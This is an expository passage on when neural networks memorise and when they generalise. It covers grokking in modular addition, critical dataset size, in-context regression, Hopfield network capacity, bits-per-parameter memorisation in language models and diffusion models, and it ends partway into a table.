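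Baker and colleagues tested the method on a language model with three million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers. They measured every head's response to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from each of several kinds of text, then looked for the main patterns of variation. One pattern, in which the heads mostly responded alike, accounted for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. The next accounted for only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it distinguished the induction circuit from the other heads. This circuit is a known group of heads that continues repeated sequences, such as by predicting "cat" after "the cat … the".

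Susceptibilities could also reveal a nearby breaking point. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied a closely related quantity, the effect of giving one training example more weight on the loss for another. When the posterior is split between two solutions with shares p and 1 − p, this effect includes a term proportional to p(1 − p). The term is largest when the split is even, and for examples on which the two solutions disagree most. With the odds in the table above, p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the switch but only 0.03 at 400 examples, so the signal would be strong only near the breaking point. In practice the sampling stays close to one trained network, so it may miss a second solution far away.

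Lee and colleagues saw such changes in a small network that learned to tell animals from plants and then mammals from birds. At first, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow", since both are animals. Later, when it had to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining the network without "dog" gave a similar pattern. These changes happened over training time, with a fixed dataset.

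In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 15 million parameters to generate 16 × 16 grids in which filled cells form a connected path from bottom to top. The model's susceptibilities suggested that it would learn about these paths faster from sparser grids. When they retrained it on data containing more sparse grids, it did learn faster, and with more dense grids it learned more slowly. They did not systematically check how much the susceptibility measurements depend on the settings of the sampling method.

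### Choosing the data to get a structure

Wang and Murfet run the calculation in reverse, starting from a desired change in the network's internal structure and solving for the smallest change in the data that should produce it. They call this patterning.

In the main experiment, networks had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but was wrongly nested, such as "))((". A rule that checks the nesting and a rule that only counts the brackets therefore both fit the training data perfectly. The nesting rule rejects the omitted strings and the counting rule accepts them, so only testing a network on those strings can show which rule it has learned.

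Since both rules have zero training loss, the posterior should in theory favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find strings that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. Strings that were properly nested apart from two extra closing brackets at the end raised it for the nesting rule. Strings with nearly equal counts of opening and closing brackets, but with closing brackets ahead for more of their length, seemed to raise it for the counting rule. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them to the training data doesn't directly distinguish between the rules.

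They then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data and tested them on the omitted strings:

| Training data | Average accuracy on omitted strings |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. Their learning curve on ordinary strings could look identical to that of a group in which about half the networks check the nesting.

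The experiment supports the idea that gradient descent favours solutions with a low λ, which Wang and Murfet acknowledge is still a hypothesis. It doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the extra strings made one rule easier to learn for reasons unrelated to the posterior. Wang and Murfet chose the almost-equal strings to raise λ for the counting rule. The strings worked, but λ unexpectedly fell for both rules, and much further for the nesting rule. They suspect that the change in the data was too large for a method that assumes very small changes.

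## Networks with two known solutions: which one wins as data grows

Wang and Murfet could tell which bracket rule a network had learned because they already knew both rules. Researchers can make a similar check on two other tasks as the training data grows. One is addition on a clock face, where researchers have worked out the generalising solution in detail. The other is linear regression from examples in a prompt, where formulas give the answers that a memorising network and a generalising network should each produce.

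### Grokking

Modular addition wraps around like a clock. With a modulus of 113, 0 follows 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible addition problems. Experimenters train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to do as well on the unseen questions.

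The delay before a network generalises depends strongly on the amount of data. On a table of combined permutations, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, each 1% cut in the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. So a network may fail to generalise from a small dataset because training favours the memorising solution at that size, or because the experimenter stopped too early.

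### The trigonometric solution

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 after training on 30% of the table. It treats addition as rotation:

1. For a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, the network turns a into the angle 2πka/113 and represents its sine and cosine. It does the same for b.
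2. It multiplies these together to get the sine and cosine of the two angles' sum, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score, or logit, proportional to a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the frequencies.

When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1, so no other answer can score higher. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.9985, only just below the right answer's 1. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

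Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five reduced it by 70%.

They could also track the two solutions separately during training. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), the network memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it built the trigonometric solution, while the training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers. Someone watching the test loss would therefore have dated the change thousands of epochs after it began.

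### Why memorising becomes more expensive

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues suggested that the two solutions must become equally complex at some size of training set. Varma and colleagues made this measurable with their critical dataset size. They define a solution's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

Even after a network answers every training question correctly, larger logits reduce the loss by making the answers more confident. But larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If two solutions both contribute to the logits, training can reduce the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by relying more on the efficient one, which produces larger logits from weights of the same size. Only the memorising solution needs extra weight for new examples, so only its efficiency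 falls as the training set grows.

Varma and colleagues built a simple model of this competition. Let w_G and w_M be the logits that the generalising and memorising solutions supply, and let P_G and P_M be the norms they need to supply a logit of 1. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a logit of w needs a norm of w^(1/κ)P. For a fixed total logit w_G + w_M, training has to minimise

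P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ)

If κ is less than 2, the cheapest option is a mixture of the two solutions. Setting the derivatives equal gives

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2 in their simulation, which makes the exponent 3. If the memorising solution needs twice the norm of the generalising one, the generalising one supplies eight times as much of the logit. If κ is more than 2, any mixture needs a larger norm than the more efficient solution alone, so the network should end up with only one. The theory doesn't determine whether κ is above or below 2 in a real transformer.

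The critical dataset size is the size at which P_M has grown to equal P_G. Weight decay strength multiplies both terms equally, so changing it shouldn't change the critical size.

### Testing the critical size

To measure the norm needed for memorising alone, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which have no pattern to learn. For the generalising solution, they used networks that were trained on large datasets and had at least 95% trigonometric output. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, while the generalising networks needed the same norm at every size. Results varied widely with the random starting weights, and a few memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some generalising ones.

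The theory also predicts that a network can lose a generalising solution, an effect Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table until every answer was correct, then continued training on only a small part of it, without adding new or conflicting examples. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the removed questions fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining questions stayed at 100%. The fall was sharp and happened at almost the same amount of remaining data for every strength of weight decay they tested. Most of the nine other tasks they tried gave the same result.

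In ungrokking, the network still fits its training set perfectly, but its internal solution changes and its error on new data rises. This breaking point appears when data is removed, so the error falls as the dataset grows.

Near the critical size, a network can in theory settle on a mixture of the two solutions and answer only some new questions correctly. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with partial accuracy, one of them at 83%. This is fairly weak evidence for a stable mixture, because other runs paused at partial accuracy before changing again. One network trained on 1,532 examples stayed near 55% for ten million epochs before reaching 100%. The ungrokking runs are better evidence, because those at intermediate dataset sizes also settled at intermediate accuracy.

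The critical size appears to depend on how the network starts. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, but networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification. At small sizes, the networks that started from the generalising solution also ended with lower training loss than networks trained from scratch, so ordinary training had missed a better solution. The lower figure is probably closer to the size at which the two solutions are equally efficient, while the higher one also reflects how hard the generalising solution is to find.

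In neither case was the network running out of room. Each answer modulo 113 takes at most log₂113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so 1,000 answers take about 6,800 bits, and this transformer has roughly 226,000 weights. (Experimenters can measure the storage limit separately: *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) did so by giving all 12,769 questions random answers, and found that larger models memorised more of them.)

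The memorising solution is also less well understood than the generalising one. Varma and colleagues say they don't know how it works, so they estimate its contribution by subtracting the trigonometric part from the output. They note at least two versions, one of which stores a single answer for both a + b and b + a.

### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their explanation to be that it relies on weight decay, because networks can grok without it. Power and colleagues used none in their best-known run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient solutions, and that weight decay adds to this effect.

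Nanda and colleagues, however, saw grokking only when they used weight decay or another form of regularisation. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) traces such failures to rounding errors. Without regularisation, the logits become so extreme that the computer makes errors when it converts them to probabilities. Calculating with more digits, or using a more stable conversion, produced grokking in settings where it had been absent. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the logits in a range that the computer can convert accurately.

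Other work questions the link between generalising and small weights. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) gives two tasks, one of them modular arithmetic, in which networks grok without weight decay and end with a larger norm than they started with. This doesn't directly contradict Varma and colleagues, who compare norms at equal logits. But if nothing penalises the norm, something else must cause the networks to switch to the generalising solution.

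*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) found that a network could generalise from less data if it was trained partly to match another network's output probabilities, a method called distillation. The teacher had learned to add modulo 113, and the student was learning to add modulo 107. With 20% of the addition table, ordinary training hadn't produced generalisation after 30,000 steps. The student generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its weight norm was rising.

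Singh and colleagues put the critical size at about 25% of the table and conclude that distillation works below it. But some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised from 12–16% of a very similar table after millions of epochs. So at 20%, the generalising solution may already have been the more efficient one, and the teacher may only have helped the student find it sooner. The two groups used different training settings, so this comparison is rough.

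Researchers can study learning speed separately from the critical size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses measured times for memorising and generalising to predict the model size at which grokking begins. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) distinguishes the amount of data that makes generalising possible from the amount that makes it fastest.

Training settings can also decide the outcome when the dataset doesn't change. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on the same 368 of the 529 questions in addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. Some networks memorised, some grokked and some never fitted the training set. Others fitted it and then forgot it. One of these, trained with about ten times as much weight decay as an example that grokked, peaked at 95% training accuracy and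 ended at 20%. The critical size can therefore be independent of weight decay only over a limited range.

Varma and colleagues also point out that modular addition is unusual in having two clearly separate groups of solutions. A language model needs spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the solutions for these probably differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. With many solutions in between, the change could be gradual and have no single critical size.

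### Remembering tasks or solving them

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied it in small transformers, using a task simple enough that the researchers could calculate the best possible answers.

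Each task is a list of eight weights, w. A prompt contains up to 16 inputs x with answers y = w·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. The network has to predict each answer from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues first drew M tasks at random, then built every training prompt from one of those tasks with new inputs and new noise. They usually trained on 128 million prompts whatever the value of M, so increasing M added more tasks but not more prompts.

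One good strategy is to remember all M tasks and work out which one the prompt probably comes from. Its estimate of the weights is an average of the remembered tasks:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The sum over j runs over the examples so far, so tasks that fit them well get most of the weight. No predictor does better on the training tasks.

The other strategy is to ignore the training tasks and solve each problem afresh with ridge regression:

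ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

This is the best strategy for new tasks drawn from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. The penalty σ² matches the earlier formula for the best penalty, dσ²/|β|², because the squared length of w averages d.

To see the difference with a single weight, suppose a network has trained on only two tasks, with slopes of 1 and −1, and the prompt contains four examples at x = 1.

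| Answers in the prompt | Slope from remembering | Slope from ridge regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1 (a training task) | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| All 3 (a new task) | 1.00 | 2.82 |

Remembering is slightly better on the old task and useless on the new one.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved much like the remembering predictor. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the remembering predictor could. Raventós and colleagues also kept the tasks the same and trained on more prompts. Below a threshold of between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 to 32,768), the extra prompts made the network behave more like the remembering predictor. Above it, they moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though remembering would have given a lower training loss.

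Defining the breaking point as the first clear departure from remembering would put it near 64 tasks instead, at least 256 times lower.

The three kinds of break also look different here. The noise prevents an exact fit at any M. As M grows, the error on fresh prompts from the training tasks rises towards that of ridge regression, because knowing the list of tasks helps less when the list is long. Meanwhile, the error on new tasks falls. Whether the change looks harmful or helpful can therefore depend on which tasks are in the test.

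Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had memorized the training tasks imprecisely. They compared the transformer with a predictor that used blurred versions of those tasks, with the amount of blur chosen to work best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, which suggests that imprecise memorization doesn't explain its performance.

For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making this transformer deeper or wider raised it. Doubling the number of weights per task from 8 to 16, and again to 32, roughly doubled the threshold each time.

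In regression, weight decay lowered the threshold, which seems to conflict with the result for modular addition. The results probably differ because both solutions to modular addition can fit the training set equally well, so the strength of the penalty doesn't affect which one is favored. In regression, remembering has the lower training loss, and a stronger penalty can outweigh that advantage with fewer tasks.

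### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. The logarithm of the odds in favour of remembering is

γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the training loss is with remembering. ΔK is the extra complexity of remembering. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each strategy's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs, then raise each estimate to a power β before taking the difference. They fit α, β and γ to the behaviour of the trained networks.

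As in the Bayesian comparison of the pentagon and the hexagon, a simpler strategy with a higher loss competes with a more complex one with a lower loss. More tasks make the list longer, which increases ΔK, and they also make remembering less useful, which reduces ΔL. Both changes favour ridge regression. More training has the opposite effect, because the evidence for the strategy with lower loss builds up. At moderate numbers of tasks, a network can therefore generalise first and memorise later. Setting the odds to even gives the time of this change:

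N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

For example, if α were ½, doubling ΔK/ΔL would quadruple N*. In experiments, the time did increase more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

The formula predicted the networks' answers well with only three fitted numbers for each group of 11 training runs. It explained 97% of the variance on average in regression, and its predictions were also good for a classification task and a task where the networks guessed the contents of urns. Wider networks memorised more, and their fitted penalty on complexity was correspondingly smaller.

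The measure of complexity is the weakest part of this account. The length of a strategy's compressed program may not match how hard that strategy is for a transformer to carry out. In three of the classification conditions, the two strategies had almost the same measured complexity when there were few tasks, although the networks clearly tended to use the remembering strategy. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the generalising strategy by five to correct this. They also chose tasks on which two strategies explain nearly all the behaviour.

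Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. They found that networks with 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to both ridge regression and the remembering predictor during training, but approached the latter faster. By their formula, such networks should eventually switch to remembering, though this could take extremely long. They didn't observe the switch in these networks, which were still getting closer to ridge regression after 100,000 steps. Raventós and colleagues had trained their smaller transformer for two million steps, four times as long as usual, and the threshold hadn't moved, but it's still unknown whether it ever would.

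*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a simpler model. The training loss falls steadily whatever the number of tasks, but the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

### From a crossing to a cost

The breaking point in these experiments lets us compare the weight norms that the two solutions need. In modular addition, we could train networks on random answers, measure how the norm needed to memorise them grows with the amount of data, and read off its value at the critical size. If the theory is right, the generalising solution needs the same norm. Any other method of addition with that norm would give the same critical size, so the size alone can't show that the network uses sines and cosines. Nanda and colleagues found that by examining the weights.

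Networks that use the trigonometric method can also break at different training set sizes. Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others, and that the random starting weights determine which set a network uses.

For in-context regression, even the switch is visible only in the networks' predictions. A transformer could produce the ridge solution by inverting a matrix or by approaching it in small steps, as gradient descent does. Raventós and colleagues compared predictions, so they would have found the same threshold for either method if the predictions matched.

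## Storage measurements: what happens when a memory is full

Varma and colleagues used random answers to measure the weight norm that memorising requires. Random answers can also be used to measure how much a network can hold in total, because the network must have stored whatever it gets right beyond chance. The oldest result of this kind is for a network simple enough that we can calculate its breaking point by hand.

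### A memory that collapses

The physicist John Hopfield described the network in 1982. It has N units, each set to +1 or −1, and a weight between every pair of units. A pattern is one setting of all the units. If aᵢ(p) is the value of unit i in pattern p, the rule for storing P patterns is

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₚ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

Each pattern adds 1/N to the weight between two units if they have the same value in it, and subtracts 1/N if they differ. To recall a pattern, we set the units to a damaged copy of it and update them one at a time. Each unit takes the sign of the weighted sum of the other units' values. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) explains that no update can raise a quantity called the energy, so the network always stops changing, ideally at the stored pattern.

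Suppose the units are already in pattern 1. That pattern's own contribution to the total at unit i is aᵢ(1), which pushes the unit to stay as it is with a strength of 1. Every other pattern p contributes

(1/N) Σⱼ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p) aⱼ(1)

If the patterns are random, this is a sum of about N random signs divided by N, so it has a mean of zero and a variance of about 1/N. There are nearly P other patterns, so their combined interference has a variance of about P/N. The unit flips if the interference points the wrong way and is larger than 1. For normally distributed interference, the chance of this is

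½ erfc(√(N/2P))

where erfc is the standard function for the tails of a normal distribution. With 1,000 units, this gives:

| Patterns P | P/N | Chance that a unit flips | Wrong units per pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.0004% | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.8 |
| 138 | 0.138 | 0.36% | 3.6 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 1.3% | 13 |
| 300 | 0.30 | 3.4% | 34 |

At around 100 patterns, the network stops storing them exactly, and a typical pattern has about one wrong unit. Nothing special seems to happen at 138 patterns. But as Pham recounts, Hopfield found by experiment that recall fails at about 0.15N patterns, and Daniel Amit and colleagues calculated a limit of about 0.14N in 1985. Beyond that limit, the network loses all its patterns at once.

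The table doesn't show this because it covers only the first round of updates. In later rounds, wrong units weaken pattern 1's own push from 1 to 1 − 2f, where f is the fraction of units that are wrong. This effect is small. At P = 0.138N, it would raise the error rate from 0.36% to 0.38%, and if it were the only effect, some recall would be possible up to about P = 0.64N. The errors also strengthen interference from the other patterns, which is more serious. A unit flips only where the other patterns' combined push opposes pattern 1's and is stronger, so the errors make the network's state slightly more like those other patterns. Their interference then grows at every unit, which flips more units.

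If the errors settle down, the final share of wrong units is ½ erfc(y), where y satisfies

√(2P/N) = erf(y)/y − (2/√π) e^(−y²)

and erf(y) is 1 − erfc(y). The right-hand side is never larger than about 0.525, so there is no solution near the stored pattern once P exceeds 0.138N. Just below this limit, the feedback has raised the variance of the interference by about half, and the errors settle at 1.6%. Just above it, they keep spreading until the pattern is lost.

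### False memories

The network can also settle into states that nobody stored. Suppose each unit takes the majority value of patterns 1, 2 and 3. This state agrees with each of the three at three quarters of the units, so each pattern pushes with half its normal strength. Where all three agree, their combined push is 1.5. Where one differs from the other two, it is 0.5. In both cases it points towards the majority value, so the state is stable as long as there isn't too much interference. It is more fragile than a stored pattern because some of its units have a push of only 0.5, while every unit in a stored pattern has a push of 1.

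Some false memories are a majority vote of three stored patterns. Each of the three matches the false memory at three quarters of the units, while an unrelated random pattern would match at about half, so we could use the false memory to test whether the network had stored a particular pattern. The blend is also evidence that all the patterns share the same weights, because a memory with a separate slot for each pattern could run out of slots but wouldn't blend them. Some other false memories look random and are less informative.

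The collapse at 0.138N also depends on the patterns being random. Pham describes 2025 work by Kalaj and colleagues on patterns that share an underlying structure. A network overloaded with such patterns formed new resting states close to examples it had never stored, and it could still recall the stored ones.

### How the storage rule sets the limit

Elizabeth Gardner showed in 1988 that with the best possible weights, a network of this kind can store 2N random patterns, over 14 times as many as with Hopfield's rule. Each unit is then a perceptron, a classifier that adds up its weighted inputs and returns the sign of the total. For every stored pattern, it has to compute its own value from the values of the other units.

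The limit of two patterns per weight comes from a count that Thomas Cover published in 1965. There are 2ᴾ ways to label P points with +1 or −1. As long as the points have no special alignment, a perceptron with N weights can produce

2 Σₖ C(P − 1, k), for k from 0 to N − 1

of them, where C(P − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from P − 1. At P = 2N this is exactly half of all the labellings. The change is sharp in large perceptrons. With 1,000 weights, a perceptron can fit a random labelling of 1,900 points 99% of the time, but can fit one of 2,100 points only 1.5% of the time. Least-squares regression with 1,000 weights already loses its exact fit after 1,000 noisy examples, because it has to match a precise number each time and the perceptron only has to match a sign.

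A random label is one bit, so the perceptron stores up to 2 bits per weight. Hopfield's rule stores 0.138N patterns of N bits each in about N²/2 different weights, which is roughly 0.28 bits per weight. A network that fails at 138 patterns could therefore have 1,000 units and Hopfield's rule, or 69 units and the best possible weights.

### Random strings in language models

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of small transformers with the same design as GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They trained the models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂2,048 = 11 bits, or 704 bits per string. Because the tokens are random, no model can predict a new string better than chance.

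The measure is based on compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, can store a string in about −log₂p bits, where p is the probability that a model gives the string. Without the model, a random string of 64 tokens takes 704 bits. If the trained model gives each correct token a probability of ½, the string takes 64 bits, so the model has stored the other 640. Adding up these savings over the whole training set gives the total number of bits stored. This total is more informative than a count of the strings the model can reproduce, because it includes partly stored strings.

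When the training set was small, the models stored all of it. As it grew, the total number of stored bits levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took each model's highest total as its capacity. Training may not find the best weights, so this total is a lower bound on the true capacity. With the largest datasets the total was lower, which they attributed to unfinished training.

They estimate that models of this kind can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Across networks of different shapes, the average was 3.51 bits when each parameter was a 16-bit number and 3.83 bits when it was a 32-bit number. Doubling the precision therefore added only 9% to the capacity. Some of the 16-bit results were:

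| Layers | Width | Parameters | Bits stored | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 32 | 169,000 | 485,000 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 64 | 235,000 | 927,000 | 3.94 |
| 4 | 128 | 1.06 million | 3.75 million | 3.53 |
| 1 | 256 | 1.33 million | 3.83 million | 2.88 |
| 8 | 256 | 6.86 million | 25.1 million | 3.65 |

The largest of these networks can store about 35,700 strings, so it should stop fitting its training set exactly when the set grows beyond that size. With twice as many strings, it can store only half of each on average, and its training error rises to about 5.5 bits per token. With ten times as many, the error is 9.9 bits, close to the 11 bits expected from pure guessing.

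Morris and colleagues also tested whether capacity predicts the breaking point. They kept the number of strings at 4,096 and varied their length, using a network with about 670,000 parameters. At 32 tokens each, the strings contained 1.44 million bits in total, and the network stored essentially all of them. At 256 tokens each, they contained 11.5 million bits, and the network stored 2.44 million. The predictions were off by 1.7% on average across all lengths.

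In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. This need not conflict with the figure for random strings, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual knowledge a model holds. A model may need extra parameters to store a fact in a form it can use to answer questions, whereas it only has to make random strings more predictable. The toy network that memorised a table of random bits also stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the figure varies with the task and the network.

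### What can be inferred from a capacity

The one-layer and four-layer networks in the table have almost the same capacity, 3.83 and 3.75 million bits. They would fail at nearly the same number of strings, even though only the four-layer network can process a string in stages. The capacity measures how much each network stored, but not whether the information is in separate places, in overlapping directions like the polygons of Henighan and colleagues, or stored in some other way.

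We can learn more from a model that keeps reproducing its training data after its memory should be full. A transformer with one million parameters has room for about 5,000 random strings. If a model of that size reproduced 50,000 strings of the same length exactly, it could have stored no more than about a tenth of their content by rote, so it must have captured some pattern in them, though we wouldn't know which one. This argument doesn't work when the data is small enough to memorize. At 3.5 bits per parameter, the transformer that learned addition modulo 113 could store the whole table nine times over, so a perfect score alone can't show that it learned to add.

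### Real text

A model can predict a passage of real text well without having stored it, so Morris and colleagues compared each trained model with a reference model that had learned from much more text. They counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the trained model predicted it better than the reference did. For example, if the reference needs 200 bits to encode a passage, a trained model that needs 150 has memorised 50 bits, and one that needs 230 has memorised none.

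Morris and colleagues trained models on different amounts of deduplicated web text, cut into 64-token passages. As the training set grew, the number of memorised bits rose towards the model's capacity and then fell. The error on new text peaked when the information in the training set was close to the capacity, and then dropped quickly. This happened at around 100,000 passages, depending on the model's size. They describe this as double descent and call the start of generalisation "grokking", although here it occurs as the dataset grows rather than during a single training run.

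Another test measured how often the models could continue a passage correctly from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small sets continued every training passage correctly. Models trained on large sets succeeded about as often on new passages as on training passages, so they no longer needed to have memorised a training passage to continue it correctly.

Some passages remained memorised. In a model with 20 million parameters trained on 65,536 passages, the most strongly memorised passages tended to contain rare words. Of the top 20, 17 included non-English text, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one whole Japanese passage when given only its first token. By contrast, models trained on random strings spread their capacity fairly evenly across the strings.

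Capacity also helped predict the behaviour of larger models. A common way to test whether a passage was in the training data is to check whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts how well this test works from the ratio of capacity to dataset size. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the formula predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters at three dataset sizes. The actual scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. For a model with 124 million parameters, the middle prediction was also 0.75, but the actual score was 0.66.

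### Does a full memory force a model to generalise?

Morris and colleagues suggest that error on new text drops once a model can no longer store each passage separately, because it then has to save space by sharing information between passages, which leads it to generalise.

A peak at capacity isn't enough to support this theory, because Morris and colleagues also report double descent in experiments with random strings, exactly where the dataset begins to exceed the model's capacity. Random strings contain nothing to generalise, so after the peak the error can only return to chance.

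A model can do worse than chance on random strings by being overconfident. Suppose that at each position in a new string it gives a probability of 0.9 to one token and divides the rest equally among the other 2,047. The favoured token is almost always wrong, so the average error is about 14.3 bits, compared with 11 for guessing. If an overloaded model stores less of each string and lowers that probability to 0.01, the error falls to about 11.01 bits, even though the model has learned nothing about new strings.

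With text, the error falls far below chance, so the models generalise. But part of the drop in error just after the peak could come from the same loss of overconfidence. The larger training sets also contain more evidence about the language, which should help whether or not the memory is full. To separate these explanations, we'd need to fill a model's memory without adding evidence about the pattern, or add evidence without filling the memory. Some networks with spare capacity generalise straight away.

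*Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) came close to the first of these tests by training models of different sizes on the same data. The models were small transformers trained on single-digit addition and subtraction, without the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest network, with 1,460 parameters, solved the missing problems in all 40 attempts. Networks with 5,260 parameters or more solved every problem they had trained on but none of the missing ones. This looks like good evidence that a shortage of space leads to generalisation.

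The networks were then trained on arithmetic and 50 capital cities together. A network with 6,640 parameters could no longer learn everything, and scored 95% on addition, 97% on subtraction and 88% on capitals. It also failed all 40 attempts at the arithmetic problems missing from its training data, which it should have solved if a full memory had forced it to find the general rule. The smallest network failed all 40 too, and its accuracy on addition fell to 31%.

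The result is weak evidence against the theory. The capitals and arithmetic answers total less than 4,000 bits, while 6,640 parameters could store about 23,000 at the rate Morris and colleagues found. Either that rate doesn't apply to such tiny networks, or the network had trouble training long before it was full. The result also rests on only four missing problems. The smallest network's success was narrow too. When Barron and White tested it on problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and fewer than 5% of the subtractions.

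### From copies to new images

Image generators show a similar change as their training sets grow. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from noisy versions of its training images. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that a perfect solution to this task would generate only near-exact copies of those images. An exact fit can be harmless in regression, but it prevents a diffusion model from generating new images.

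*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) therefore treats generalisation in these models as a failure to store all the training data. The comparison with Hopfield's network has a mathematical basis. For training images a₁ to a_P and noise with variance 1/(2β), the perfect solution always moves a noisy image x towards lower values of

E(x) = −(1/β) log Σₚ exp(−β|x − aₚ|²)

This is also the energy of a dense associative memory, a modern variant of Hopfield's network that can store many more memories. With two training images and little noise, the energy has two low points, one at each image. If the standard deviation of the noise is more than half the distance between the images, the low points merge into one halfway between the images, creating a false memory that matches neither.

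With the perfect solution, these blends disappear by the end of the process, when almost no noise is left. A real network learns the solution only approximately, so experiments are needed to find out whether it produces lasting blends. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* gives an example with training points on a circle. A model trained on two points reproduced them. Low points that matched no training point first appeared with nine training points. With 1,000, the model generated points all around the circle.

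Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, looked for the same sequence in real images. They trained models on gradually larger parts of four image collections and generated a large number of images from each model. They sorted the results into three groups:

- Copies: images with a near-duplicate in the training set.
- Blends: images with a near-duplicate among the other generated images but none in the training set.
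- New images: images with no near-duplicate in either.

A blend therefore has to be an image that the model produces repeatedly, as a network with a false memory would. One example was an aeroplane with a large wing that no training image had. Another was a shirt with one sleeve, although the training shirts had two sleeves or none.

Pham's 2026 thesis gives the details. There were 38 training-set sizes for each collection, from two images up to the whole collection, and each model generated four times as many images as it had trained on. Copies gave way to new images as the training set grew, and blends were most common in between:

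| Image collection | Copying starts to fall | Blends peak | Copying levels off |
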